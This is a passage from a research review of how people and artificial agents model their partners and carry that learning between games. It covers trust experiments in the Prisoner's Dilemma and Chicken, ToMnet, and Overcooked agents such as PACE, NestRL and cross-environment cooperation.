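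Guennouni and Speekenbrink thought rules of this general kind were less likely. The simplest rule for beating level 2 is easier than the one for level 1, yet people in the first experiment found level 2 harder. When asked afterwards, many participants also described their opponent's strategy in "I think that you think" terms. This is reasonable evidence that some people modelled the opponent, although the early scores alone do not show it.

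### Trust in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues (2012), in *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction*, studied two games in which both players can gain by cooperating. In each round, two people choose A or B without seeing the other's choice:

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken Game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both choose A | −1 each | −10 each |
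| One chooses A, the other B | 10 for A, −10 for B | 10 for A, −1 for B |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing A earns a player more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, but a pair does best over many rounds if both keep choosing B. In Chicken, a pair does better by taking turns choosing A, so that each player alternates between 10 and −1 points, an average of 4.5. Each solution requires trust, because a player who chooses B can lose points if the other does not reciprocate.

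Sixty pairs played 200 rounds of each game with the same partner, some starting with the Prisoner's Dilemma and some with Chicken. Pairs took turns in Chicken more often after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma (both choosing B) more often after playing Chicken. The second effect was statistically much clearer (p < 0.001, against p = 0.044 for the first). The first effect is hard to explain as repetition of old moves, because taking turns means making opposite choices and switching every round, while cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma means both making the same choice every time. Pairs also repeated old moves. After the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were more likely to both choose B in Chicken, especially early on, although taking turns would have earned them more.

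Juvina and colleagues attribute the transfer to trust. Pairs that cooperated more in the first game rated each other more trustworthy afterwards, with a correlation of 0.75 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.42 for Chicken. Those ratings predicted cooperation in the second game, with a correlation of 0.47 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.28 for Chicken. These correlations are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it, because generous people may both trust more and cooperate more in any game.

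Their computer model of a player keeps two running totals. The first, trust, rises when the other player cooperates and falls when they do not. The second, willingness to invest in trust, rises when both players choose A and falls when an attempt to cooperate goes unanswered. The totals determine what the simulated player tries to achieve:

- If trust is positive, it tries to raise the pair's joint payoff without being exploited.
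- If only willingness to invest is positive, it tries to raise the other player's payoff, in the hope of restarting cooperation.
- If neither is positive, it tries to come out as far ahead of the other player as possible.

Because the totals carry over, a simulated pair that learned to trust each other in the first game starts the second looking for a joint solution. The model matched the human results closely, but the researchers had adjusted its settings by hand to fit them. *Reciprocal Trust Mediates Deep Transfer of Learning Between Games of Strategic Interaction*, a 2013 journal report of this work, also stresses the relationship between the two players. Juvina, Lebiere and Gonzalez (2015), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Strategic Interaction*, conclude that features of the games or of the individuals cannot explain all of the transfer unless that relationship is included.

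Trust in this sense is a very limited partner model. It covers only whether the other player is likely to cooperate, which may be why it carries over to a new game so easily.

### The same games with a scripted partner

Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, published the trust model's predictions in advance and then tested them on 320 people. Each person played two 50-round games, either the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken or one of them twice, with a program they believed was another person. The payoffs were also smaller. In both games, players who both cooperated by choosing B still earned 1 each, and a player who chose A against B earned 4. The one who chose B lost 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Chicken. If both chose A, each lost 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 4 in Chicken. Taking turns choosing A in Chicken therefore earned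 each player an average of 1.5 a round.

The relevant program played tit-for-tat, copying the person's previous choice, in 90 per cent of rounds. In the rest, a "trustworthy" version cooperated and an "untrustworthy" version did not. A second strategy went on choosing A whenever it had just profited from doing so, which made taking turns impossible. The table shows how often people reached the best joint outcome with tit-for-tat:

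| Outcome | Partner | Game played first | Game played second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns in Chicken | Trustworthy | 19% | 15% |
| Taking turns in Chicken | Untrustworthy | 16% | 16% |
| Both choosing B in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Trustworthy | 34% | 35% |
| Both choosing B in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Untrustworthy | 16% | 30% |

Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma first did not help people take turns in Chicken, and with the trustworthy partner they took turns slightly less often. When people played Chicken first, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose only with the untrustworthy partner. Collins and colleagues attribute that rise to people repeating a familiar move, because both players choosing B had also been more common than taking turns in the earlier game of Chicken. The rise itself is uncertain, because the article gives mutual cooperation in that condition as 30 per cent in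 one place and 15.45 per cent in another. If the lower figure is right, there was no transfer at all.

The trust model had correctly predicted no improvement in Chicken. Across all 16 conditions, its predictions correlated at 0.66 with people's behaviour, compared with 0.50 for the best of five versions without trust. They were close to useless, though, in three of the conditions that began with Chicken. People who trusted the program more after the first game also cooperated more in the second, but trust accounted for only 10 per cent of the variation, and some of that may reflect the program's continued good or bad behaviour.

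The effect may have disappeared because people need a real partner to transfer cooperation, but the games were also a quarter as long as in the earlier study, the payoffs were different, and people earned money for their points. Any of these changes might explain the result.

### Carrying over a habit instead of a model

A person could also improve in a second game without carrying over anything about the other player. *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games* (Spiliopoulos, 2015) showed this with simulated players. Each was a neural network that took the eight payoffs of a two-player game as input and gave a probability for each of its two actions. After every round, it adjusted towards the best reply to the other player's move. It had no memory of earlier rounds and met a random opponent each time, so it could not model any particular player.

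Groups of ten networks played 70,000 games of one kind and then, with learning switched off, 1,000 games of another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, networks trained on Chicken earned an average of 0.107, while those trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma earned −0.109. The networks had no trust and no partner model, yet this difference is in the same direction as the clearer of the two effects Juvina and colleagues found. The other effect depends on taking turns, which the networks cannot do because they do not remember the last round. Trust therefore remains the better explanation for that effect, but the evidence for the effect is weaker, and it did not reappear with scripted partners.

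Zonca, Del Mauro and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making*, found something similar in people. They analysed 230 people who each played 45 one-off games against a computer that always made the move a perfectly rational player would make. The games came in three kinds:

- **One step.** One of the person's options is best whatever the computer does.
- **Two steps.** The computer has such an option, so the person has to spot it and reply to it.
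- **Three steps.** The person has an option that is always worse than another. The computer can rule it out, which leaves the computer with one best option, and the person has to reply to that.

Participants played a mixture of one-step, two-step and three-step games, then 15 games of a single kind, then another mixture. Those who saw the computer's choices during the middle stage improved, and some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of game. After practising one-step games, people chose correctly in 46 per cent of three-step games, up from 26 per cent. Those who practised three-step games improved from 52 to 69 per cent in two-step games. But among people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, practising two-step games reduced correct choices in three-step games from 24 to 11 per cent.

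Zonca and colleagues also hid the payoffs behind boxes that people had to click open. After two-step practice, people studied the computer's payoffs before their own in 57 per cent of games, up from 30 per cent, regardless of the kind of game. The computer had not changed, and everyone knew that it would keep the same strategy. A good model of it would therefore have been useful in every game, but people mainly carried over an order in which to look at the payoffs.

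To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could have everyone play the second game against the same program, but tell half of them that it is their old opponent and the other half that it is a stranger. A habit would help both groups equally, but people who had modelled their old opponent should do better if they think they are still facing it. With human pairs, the experimenter could give half the players a new partner who has also just finished the first game. Juvina and colleagues kept every pair together, as Shih and colleagues did with their 23 pairs, so neither study can show how much of the benefit was specific to the partner.

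A second game in which the old replies lose would also help. After rock-paper-scissors, for example, people might have to match the program's move instead of beating it. Those who can predict the program will adapt at once, but those who have only learned a winning reply will get it wrong. The experimenter could also ask people to predict the program's move before choosing their own.

### From one partner to people in general

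People also meet new partners in familiar tasks and have to decide how much their experience with earlier partners applies. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, studied this in conversation, using a task in which a speaker describes one of several abstract figures so that a listener can pick it out. Speakers in such tasks begin with something like "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and after a few rounds say only "martini". If a new listener takes over, they go back to longer descriptions.

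Hawkins and colleagues explain this with a model that has two layers. The lower layer, φₖ, is what words mean to partner *k*. The upper layer, Θ, is how meanings vary across the whole community. After observing the data *D*ₖ from partner *k*, a person updates both:

P(φₖ, Θ | *D*ₖ) ∝ P(*D*ₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

This is Bayes' rule with one extra term, P(φₖ | Θ), which measures how usual the partner's meanings would be in the community. To form expectations about a stranger, the person combines the evidence from all previous partners and averages over the remaining uncertainty about each of them:

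P(Θ | *D*) = ∫ P(φ, Θ | *D*) *d*φ

Statisticians call this partial pooling. In a simplified case, "martini" could refer to either of two figures, and the speaker initially considers both equally likely. If *N* partners have all clearly used it for the first figure, the speaker expects the next one to do so with probability (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 67 per cent after one partner, 75 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. With no pooling, the speaker would learn about each partner separately and start at 50 per cent with each new one. With complete pooling, the speaker would treat everyone as the same person and be almost certain after the first partner.

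To test these predictions, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, for 16 trials with each partner, typing descriptions of the same four figures. Descriptions became shorter with each partner and longer again after each change of partner, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous one. Partial pooling predicts both results, whereas complete pooling does not predict the lengthening and the model without pooling does not predict the shorter first descriptions. People who were not currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

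Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence against practice alone as the explanation for speakers' shorter opening descriptions. In a 1992 experiment by Hupet and Chantraine, people repeatedly described the same items for an imagined future reader, and their descriptions did not get shorter. The more important limit of the Hawkins experiment is that the partners came from the same small group and the figures never changed. It shows how people adjust their expectations of a new partner in a familiar task, but not whether two people who have agreed on names for one set of figures would find it easier to name another set together.

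## Learned representations of partners and adaptation within a few interactions

A speaker who meets a new listener starts from what most listeners would understand and adjusts over the next few rounds. Most designs for artificial agents meant to adjust as quickly work in three stages. The agent first records what its partner has done recently. It then condenses this record into either a belief about which known type of partner this is or an embedding. Finally, its policy takes in this summary along with the current situation, so the agent can act differently with different partners in the same situation.

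In most of these designs, the agent's network weights stay fixed when it meets a new partner and only its summary of that partner changes, which is why it can adapt within a single game. The agent could in principle keep the summary and use it in the partner's next task, but few researchers have tried this.

### Updating a belief over partner types

If the agent already has a set of partner types, it can update its belief after every action:

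new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × probability that this type would take the observed action

Inverse planning applies the same rule to goals. Suppose that a robot knows two types of cook. At each opportunity, an onion cook fetches an onion with probability 0.75, fetches a dish with probability 0.20 and stands still with probability 0.05. For a server, the probabilities are 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01. The robot starts with a belief of 50 per cent in each. If its partner fetches an onion, the two products are 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, so its belief that she is an onion cook rises to 0.375 / 0.475, or 79 per cent. The table follows this belief over three steps with two different partners:

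| Step | First partner | Belief in "onion cook" | Second partner | Belief in "onion cook" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches an onion | 79% | Stands still | 83% |
| 2 | Fetches a dish | 49% | Stands still | 96% |
| 3 | Fetches an onion | 78% | Stands still | 99% |

The second partner fits neither type. She stands still three times in a row, perhaps because she is on the phone. An onion cook is five times as likely as a server to stand still, so the robot is almost certain that she is an onion cook and predicts a 75 per cent chance that she will fetch an onion next. An onion cook would stand still three times in a row only once in 8,000 tries, but the robot loses this evidence that she fits neither type when it rescales its probabilities to add up to 100 per cent.

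A designer can restore the warning by adding a third type that takes each action with equal probability. If this type starts with 10 per cent of the belief and the other two share the rest equally, its share rises to over 98 per cent after the same three steps. The robot can then switch to a cautious policy that works with any partner.

A robot that has formed a strong belief about its partner is slow to adapt when the partner changes strategy. If someone fetches ten onions in a row and then switches to serving, she has to fetch about ten dishes before the robot's belief that she is handling onions falls back to 50 per cent. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, use a rule called fixed share, which redistributes a little of the belief among all the types after each step so that none becomes negligible. They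 also learn the types from recorded games, using a network to compress the recordings into embeddings and a clustering algorithm to group these into strategies. They tried the agent with unfamiliar people in a version of Overcooked, which tests adaptation to new partners but not transfer to a new task.

### The Machine Theory of Mind network

An early attempt to learn the whole inference from data was the ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) described in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It watches an agent move around small mazes and predicts what the agent will do next. Each maze is a grid of 11 by 11 squares with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. The ToMnet has three parts:

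- **The character net** reads how the agent behaved in earlier mazes. It turns each recording into a list of numbers and adds the lists together to form the agent's character embedding.
- **The mental state net** reads what the agent has done so far in the current maze, together with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding.
- **The prediction net** takes in both embeddings and the current state of the maze. It predicts the agent's next step, the objects it will pick up and the squares it will visit.

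Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together to reduce errors in these predictions. The network's weights come to encode what the training agents have in common, while each agent's character embedding encodes what is specific to that agent.

"Machine Theory of Mind" first tested its prediction network, ToMnet, on agents that moved at random but had individual tendencies, such as usually going left. After training on 1,000 agents of one kind, ToMnet came close to the best possible Bayesian inference for that kind, but it predicted other kinds less well. The paper then used agents that planned a route to a favourite object. From a single recording of an agent, ToMnet could distinguish those that would cross the maze for their favourite from those that took whatever was nearest.

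The hardest agents to predict were trained by reinforcement learning. Their reward was highest when they visited a marked square first and then took their preferred object. There were three types: blind agents with memory, agents that saw nearby squares but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. The training set contained 120 agents, ten for each combination of type and one of four preferred objects. The test set contained another 120, trained from ten further random initialisations. The test agents were therefore new, but their types and preferred objects had all appeared in training. The test mazes were also new, but they came from the same random generator as the training mazes.

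For each test agent, the ToMnet saw four earlier mazes and made predictions about another one. This makes it one of the few studies in which a model of an agent had to hold in a new layout, although the agent's goals and the rules of the maze stayed the same. Rabinowitz and colleagues also included a version of the wrong-partner control, in which they shuffled the character embeddings among agents. Converting their average errors into probabilities gives the following figures for test agents, where guessing among the five possible actions would give 20 per cent:

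| Version of the ToMnet | Typical probability given to the agent's actual next step |
|---|---|
| No character net or mental state net | 33% |
| Mental state net only | 38% |
| Both nets | 48% |
| Both nets, but with another agent's character embedding | 18% |

The ToMnet did worse with another agent's embedding than with none, as happened with the news readers' histories. The fairer comparison is therefore between 38 and 48 per cent, and that difference is the gain from using data on this agent's behaviour in other mazes.

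In some mazes, the objects swapped places as the agent reached the marked square. If this happened out of the agent's sight, the agent went on behaving as though nothing had moved. The ToMnet predicted that the agent would act on this outdated belief, even though the ToMnet's own input showed the swap. It made much the same predictions when its training data contained no swaps. However, it did not learn a sharp boundary between swaps the agent could see and those it couldn't, and it predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent slightly.

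The ToMnet saw the entire maze and predicted the behavior of agents that were alone in it, without ever having to act itself. The experiments show that an embedding of an agent can help predict that agent's behavior in a new layout, but they do not show whether it would help a partner cooperate with that agent.

### Agents that represent their partners without being told to

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their network to predict other agents' behaviour, whereas *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tests whether an agent learns to represent its partner when it is rewarded only for soup. The ego agent plays Overcooked with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one timestep to the next. Its partners differ in how fast they do two jobs, putting ingredients in the pot and serving the soup. The ego agent can order its partner to switch jobs at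 any time, so it benefits from knowing which job suits the partner.

A partner's speed at each job is set by the number of timesteps it must wait between actions. This wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in the tests, so 0, 8 and 10 were new. Across five layouts, the ego agent made more soup with the test partners than an agent without a memory or one that had trained with a single partner. It also matched partners more closely to the job they did faster.

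The researchers then trained linear probes to read the partner's speeds from the ego agent's memory, using 46 partners in each layout. At the start of an episode the probes did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. The probes did much worse on agents that had trained with the same varied partners but could not assign jobs. These agents' memories still held some information about the partner, so the "only" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

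An agent trained with one unchanging partner never needed to tell partners apart, yet its memory held more information about partner speed than the memories of agents that could not assign jobs. Some of the information a probe finds may therefore be a by-product, since a fast partner fills the pot sooner and this affects the agent's memory. The ego agent's job assignments are better evidence that it used information about its partner.

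In another test on three layouts, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a 600-timestep episode, replacing one that was faster at handling ingredients with one that was faster at serving. Soup production fell and then recovered as the ego agent moved its new partner to the other job. The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which could sense only their own square and what they were holding. With new partners of varying competence, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without a memory.

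These tests changed the partner's abilities but not the task, so they are no evidence that the representation would carry over to another task. The researchers suggest comparing an agent that starts with its memory from the end of an earlier episode with the same partner against one that starts with a blank memory. This comparison would test transfer directly if the second episode used a different task.

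### Choosing among stored best responses

A single network trained with many different partners can learn a policy that performs tolerably with all of them but adapts to none. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. Each Alice has her own code, but Bob learns the true number after every round and has 16 rounds to work out the code. When Bob had trained with only a few Alices, one general policy did about as well as a library of specialised ones, but it fell behind as the number of Alices grew.

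Their method for Overcooked builds such a library and chooses from it during play:

1. Train ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random bonuses for events such as picking up a plate, so that the pairs develop different habits.
2. Measure how similar any two pairs are by swapping their members. If each pair scores 100 by itself and the two mixed pairs score 80 and 60, the similarity is 140 / 200 = 0.7.
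3. Sort similar pairs into clusters, with an algorithm that also chooses the number of clusters, and train one best response for each cluster.
4. For each cluster, train a network to predict a partner's next meaningful action, such as dropping an onion into a particular pot. Train one more network on all the clusters together.
5. During play, add up how far each cluster's predictions have differed from those of the general network, and use the best response for the closest cluster.

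The agent picks its first response from the library at random and can change it at every one of the episode's 400 timesteps, so it adapts within one game. Scores generally fell when the agent chose less often or considered only the partner's most recent behaviour. With ten held-out partners, the library matched or beat a single best response in six of seven layouts when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could not. When Ni and colleagues increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit, the hardest layout, both methods improved, but the library improved more than the single best response.

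The selection rule has the same weakness as the belief over two types of cook. It picks the closest cluster even if none is close, so the agent still uses a specialist's response with a partner unlike any in the training set. Ni and colleagues also trained a separate library for each layout, so the agent would need a new library to work in a new layout, even with a familiar partner. Their tests included new partners but no new layouts.

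Some earlier methods that Ni and colleagues describe need more interaction history. PECAN estimates a partner's skill from previous episodes and chooses a response to match. PALM gives the policy an embedding of the partner and fine-tunes the embedding on data from earlier interactions.

### Acting in order to identify the partner

In all of these methods, the agent can learn only from what it happens to see. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, trained an agent to go looking for information. Their method, PACE, averages everything the agent has seen and done with its current partner into an embedding. During training, a second network uses the embedding to guess which of the training partners this is, and the agent earns a bonus for making the guess easier:

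reward = task reward + *c* × probability that the second network gives to the correct partner

Ma and colleagues reduce *c* to zero during training. The bonus is also unavailable in a test because a new partner is not on the list, but by then the agent has learned which actions make partners reveal themselves.

Their version of Overcooked has six ingredients and nine recipes. A counter separates the ego agent from its partner, who handles only the ingredients and dishes that it likes, and a wall hides half the kitchen. To find out what its partner likes, the agent must walk round the wall and look, which earns no immediate reward. They trained the agent with 18 partners and tested it with nine others for five episodes each. It succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for the other methods. Without the bonus, its success rate fell to 17.3 per cent because it learned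 never to look behind the wall. With the bonus, it looked about once in five episodes.

The same idea worked in two other games:

- **A three-card poker game.** Players see each other's cards only if neither folds, so an agent may have to risk chips to learn how its opponent plays. Over 100 hands with each of ten new opponents, PACE won an average of 0.047 chips per hand, compared with 0.027 for the next-best method. It went to a showdown more often in the first ten hands, when the information was most useful.
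- **A chase.** The agent and a partner pursue two prey, and the agent can visit watchtowers to see where everyone is going. Over five episodes with each of 24 new combinations of partner and prey, PACE outscored every other method.

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long an agent will play with its partner. An agent that will play 100 hands can risk losing a few early ones to explore, while an agent with only a few games may do better to act on a rough guess. Partners may also change without warning. When Ma and colleagues replaced the partner after five of ten Overcooked episodes, the success rate over all ten was 43.5 per cent. The agent used a simple rule to detect the change from its rewards, then discarded its history and started again.

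The rules and goals of each game were the same in training and testing, so the results show fast adaptation to new partners but don't test adaptation to new tasks. If a task change made a familiar partner behave differently, an agent that relied on its rewards to detect new partners could mistake that partner for a new one and wrongly discard the history.

### Starting a small model from a large one

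Another way to adapt quickly is to keep training during the interaction, using a model small enough to update after every action. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called BLR-HAC, which first trains a large network on recorded behaviour. The network then supplies the starting weights for a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. After that, BLR-HAC updates only the logistic regression.

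Suppose that a robot is helping someone to put cups away, and the large network, trained on other people's behaviour, gives the top shelf a starting weight of 1, or a probability of 73 per cent. She puts the first cup on the bottom shelf. The prediction was off by 0.73, so with a learning rate of 1 the weight falls to 0.27 and the probability to 57 per cent. After she puts a second cup on the bottom shelf, the probability falls to 43 per cent, and the robot predicts the bottom shelf for the third. Each update is a single subtraction, whereas retraining the large network could take too long to help while she is still putting cups away.

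In a simulated task of rearranging objects on a surface, BLR-HAC predicted more accurately before any updates than small models without its learned starting weights. After updating, it did about as well as a large network that continued to train, while using far less computation. The updates fit the weights to one partner's preferences in one kind of task. Those weights would be useful in another task only if that task had the same features, as the students' practice model and aeroplane did.

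### More varied training partners are not always better

Most of these methods depend on a population of training partners, which researchers usually try to make as varied as they can. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested this practice in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used an algorithm that searches systematically for pairs of Overcooked agents that divide the work in different ways, and compared the resulting population with four from earlier methods. They then trained the same kind of recurrent agent with each population and tested it with unfamiliar partners in six layouts.

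Their own population was the most varied in the jobs its members did, but the agent trained with it was the worst teammate, with a normalised score of 0.24 compared with 0.38 to 0.51 for the other four. One possible reason is that its members differed much less in skill, since the other methods deliberately included weak partners from early in training. But variety in skill did not predict the scores well either, with a rank correlation of only 0.3.

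A better predictor was how much each agent relied on an implicit model of its partner. To measure this, Hedayatian and colleagues replaced the partner halfway through an episode with another from the training population and recorded how many points the agent lost. An agent that has built a model of its first partner should do worse when that model stops applying. The agent that scored 0.51 with strangers lost the most points. The agent trained with the most varied population scored slightly higher when its partner changed, which suggests that it played the same way with everyone.

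The rank correlation between the loss from a change of partner and the score with unfamiliar partners was 0.7. With only five populations, however, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that high about 12 per cent of the time. The measure also can't distinguish agents that ignore their partners from an ideal agent that recognises a new partner at once, because neither would lose anything from a change. The recurrent agents that could assign jobs recovered after a change of partner, and the faster an agent recovers, the less it would seem to rely on a partner model. Measuring the drop just after the change separately from the recovery would be more informative.

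These experiments varied the partners, but the training populations were made for the same game. The results may help in choosing training partners, but they do not show which population would best prepare an agent for a new task.

### Partners who adapt in return

So far, the partners have either had fixed habits or changed when the experimenter chose. People also adjust to the agent. An agent that has trained only with fixed partners can get stuck when it and a person each wait to see what the other will do, as two people might when they meet in a doorway.

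Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) address this in *NestRL* with a version of Overcooked that has three recipes. Each dish needs one ingredient from each cook, so the pair succeeds only if both choose the same recipe, and they cannot talk. The training has three levels:

- **Level 0** consists of hand-written agents with fixed behaviour, which do not model their partner.
- **Level 1** agents train with level-0 agents. They learn to wait until their partner's recipe is clear and then to follow. They committed to a recipe after their partner in 85.5 per cent of episodes.
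- **Level 2** is the agent that will work with people. It trains with level-1 agents, which wait, so it learns to go first. It committed before its partner in 79.6 per cent of episodes, and when it led, the partner adopted its recipe 84 per cent of the time.

The agents at each level stay frozen while the next level trains, so that two learners can't develop a private code together. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code can arise if the level-0 agents have none and if a single policy can do as well as possible with every agent at the level below. The proof relies on their definition of a private code as one that works with nobody who lacks it, which means that an agent that succeeds with partners who have no code cannot be using one. The second condition is hard to meet, because an agent may lose time before it knows which partner it has. In practice, agents that trained together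 succeeded every time with their training partners and 18.75 per cent of the time with new ones. The success rate of agents with nested training fell by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points with new partners.

To separate the effect of the training from that of the network, Biswas and colleagues trained several existing designs both ways. They tested each design with new level-1 partners over rounds of five episodes:

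| Design | How it represents the partner | Trained with fixed partners | Trained with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Learns to identify the partner | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | Memory across episodes, no explicit partner model | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | Predicts what the partner sees and does | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | As LIAM, with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | Summarises the previous episode | 44% | 68% |
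| NestRL | Summarises the interaction in an embedding | 63% | 82% |

Every design, including the one with no explicit partner model, did better after training with adaptive partners. The choice of training partners seems to have mattered more than the form of the representation. Each design's level-1 partners used that same design, so the two columns are easier to compare than the rows.

Longer interaction did not make up for training with fixed partners. In an earlier version of the work, *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (2026), rounds lasted either 5 or 25 episodes. The nested agent succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the short rounds and 93.5 per cent in the long ones, while PACE, which was trained with fixed partners, went from 55 to 61 per cent.

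In a harder version, each partner could make only some of the recipes. Here the level-2 agent learned, in effect, to test its partner by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner who could use that ingredient fetched the matching one after a median of 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for a partner who could not. The agent succeeded in 77 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for the other designs, which were trained with fixed partners. But when its first ingredient was wrong for the partner, it switched only 61 per cent of the time, and even then it succeeded in just 21 per cent of those episodes.

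Twenty-five people played two rounds of five episodes with the nested agent and two with PACE. They delivered the dish in 79.6 per cent of episodes with the nested agent and 52.0 per cent with PACE. Their results improved during a round with the nested agent but stayed flat with PACE. The participants rated the nested agent as more adaptive, although in simulation its main skill was getting its partners to adapt to it.

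The recipes were the same in training and testing, so again only the partner was new. Adaptive partners would also make a test of transfer harder to interpret. A person who has followed a robot's lead for ten episodes may also wait for it in the next kitchen. If the robot had recorded her as someone who waits, that record would partly reflect its own effect on her.

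## Training across many environments

An agent trained with dozens of partners in one Overcooked kitchen can still fail when the layout changes. Jha and colleagues trained agents on each of the five standard Overcooked layouts, using two methods designed for unfamiliar partners. Fictitious Co-Play pairs the ego agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their training. E3T uses a partner that sometimes acts at random and also trains the ego agent to predict its partner's actions. Both kinds of agent scored zero every time in 100 newly generated kitchens.

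An agent trained in a single kitchen earns the same reward whether it learns "go to the third square from the left and interact" or "take the onion to the pot". Adding partners doesn't change this, because they all use the same pot in the same place. The second rule earns more than the first only if the pot's position varies during training.

### Unfamiliar partners lead to unfamiliar situations

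A new partner can have much the same effect as a new layout, even if the layout itself hasn't changed. *OvercookedV2* reports that when people played in Cramped Room with trained agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in a corner or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, although they could do every step of the recipe.

The researchers measured how much of the trouble with strangers comes from this. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more that started their practice games from unusual situations. To find these situations, they paired the agents with each other, recorded the games and saved every tenth moment. Each agent then practised from the saved moments with copies of itself, so no two agents ever trained together. The table gives average scores on the three layouts where strangers had done badly:

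| Layout | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: with a stranger | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled on two of the layouts. The gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers almost disappeared in Forced Coordination, but it only shrank from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring, so clashing conventions probably still matter there.

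This is one reason to expect varied layouts to also prepare an agent for new partners. An agent trained in thousands of kitchens has often found plates in unusual places, so it should know what to do when an unfamiliar partner leaves one there.

### Averaging over partners, layouts or both

Let *S*(π, πₚ, *m*) be the average total reward when an ego agent with policy π works with partner πₚ in layout *m*. Researchers can then choose among three training objectives, where E stands for an average, *P* is a partner population and *M* is a large set of layouts:

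| What varies in training | What the ego agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Partners | E over πₚ from *P* of *S*(π, πₚ, *m*₀), with one fixed layout *m*₀ |
| Layouts | E over *m* from *M* of *S*(π, π, *m*), with a copy of itself as the partner |
| Both | E over πₚ from *P* and *m* from *M* of *S*(π, πₚ, *m*) |

All the layouts in *M* share the same rules and rewards, so a "new task" here means making the same onion soup in a kitchen with a different layout.

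McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of varied environments and varied partners in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained agents in four games, including a version of Overcooked, on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels. In all four, agents trained on more levels did better on 100 held-out levels, though they sometimes did worse on their training levels. Training with more varied partners helped in only some of the games. McKee and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

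### Two agents and two green squares

Jha and colleagues asked whether training on varied layouts alone could prepare an agent to work with unfamiliar partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), uses the second objective in the table. They first tried it on a small game, Dual Destination, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. The agents lose a point each step and earn 3 points a step while they stand on different green squares.

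In the original version, both squares are equally far from both agents. Self-play agents settle on conventions such as "I go up and you go down", which fail with strangers. CEC agents trained on versions with random starting positions and random squares, but never on the original. A perfect pair would need three steps to reach the squares in the original and would score 191 points out of a conceivable 200, or 0.955. CEC agents from separate training runs scored 0.931 together. They scored 0.966 on 100 new versions, where scores can exceed 0.955 because some random starts are closer to the squares.

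For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues' generator can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens from the five standard wall layouts. It places at least one of each object where a cook can reach it, adds a second elsewhere, and rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. Where a wall divides the kitchen, the generator puts one cook on each side. These rules are meant to ensure that the pair can deliver soup in every kitchen.

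CEC agents had never trained on the five standard layouts, yet in cross-play they outscored agents that had trained on them with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. They also did best in the 100 new kitchens. Training them for another 100 million steps on one standard layout raised their scores with unfamiliar partners on that layout but made them worse in new kitchens.

CEC's advantage over training with varied partners may depend on how well researchers set up the competing method. When *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* repeated the comparison, Fictitious Co-Play had higher cross-play scores than CEC on four of the five standard layouts. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, it scored 479 and CEC scored 251. These results don't change the finding for new kitchens, where agents trained on a single layout fail completely.

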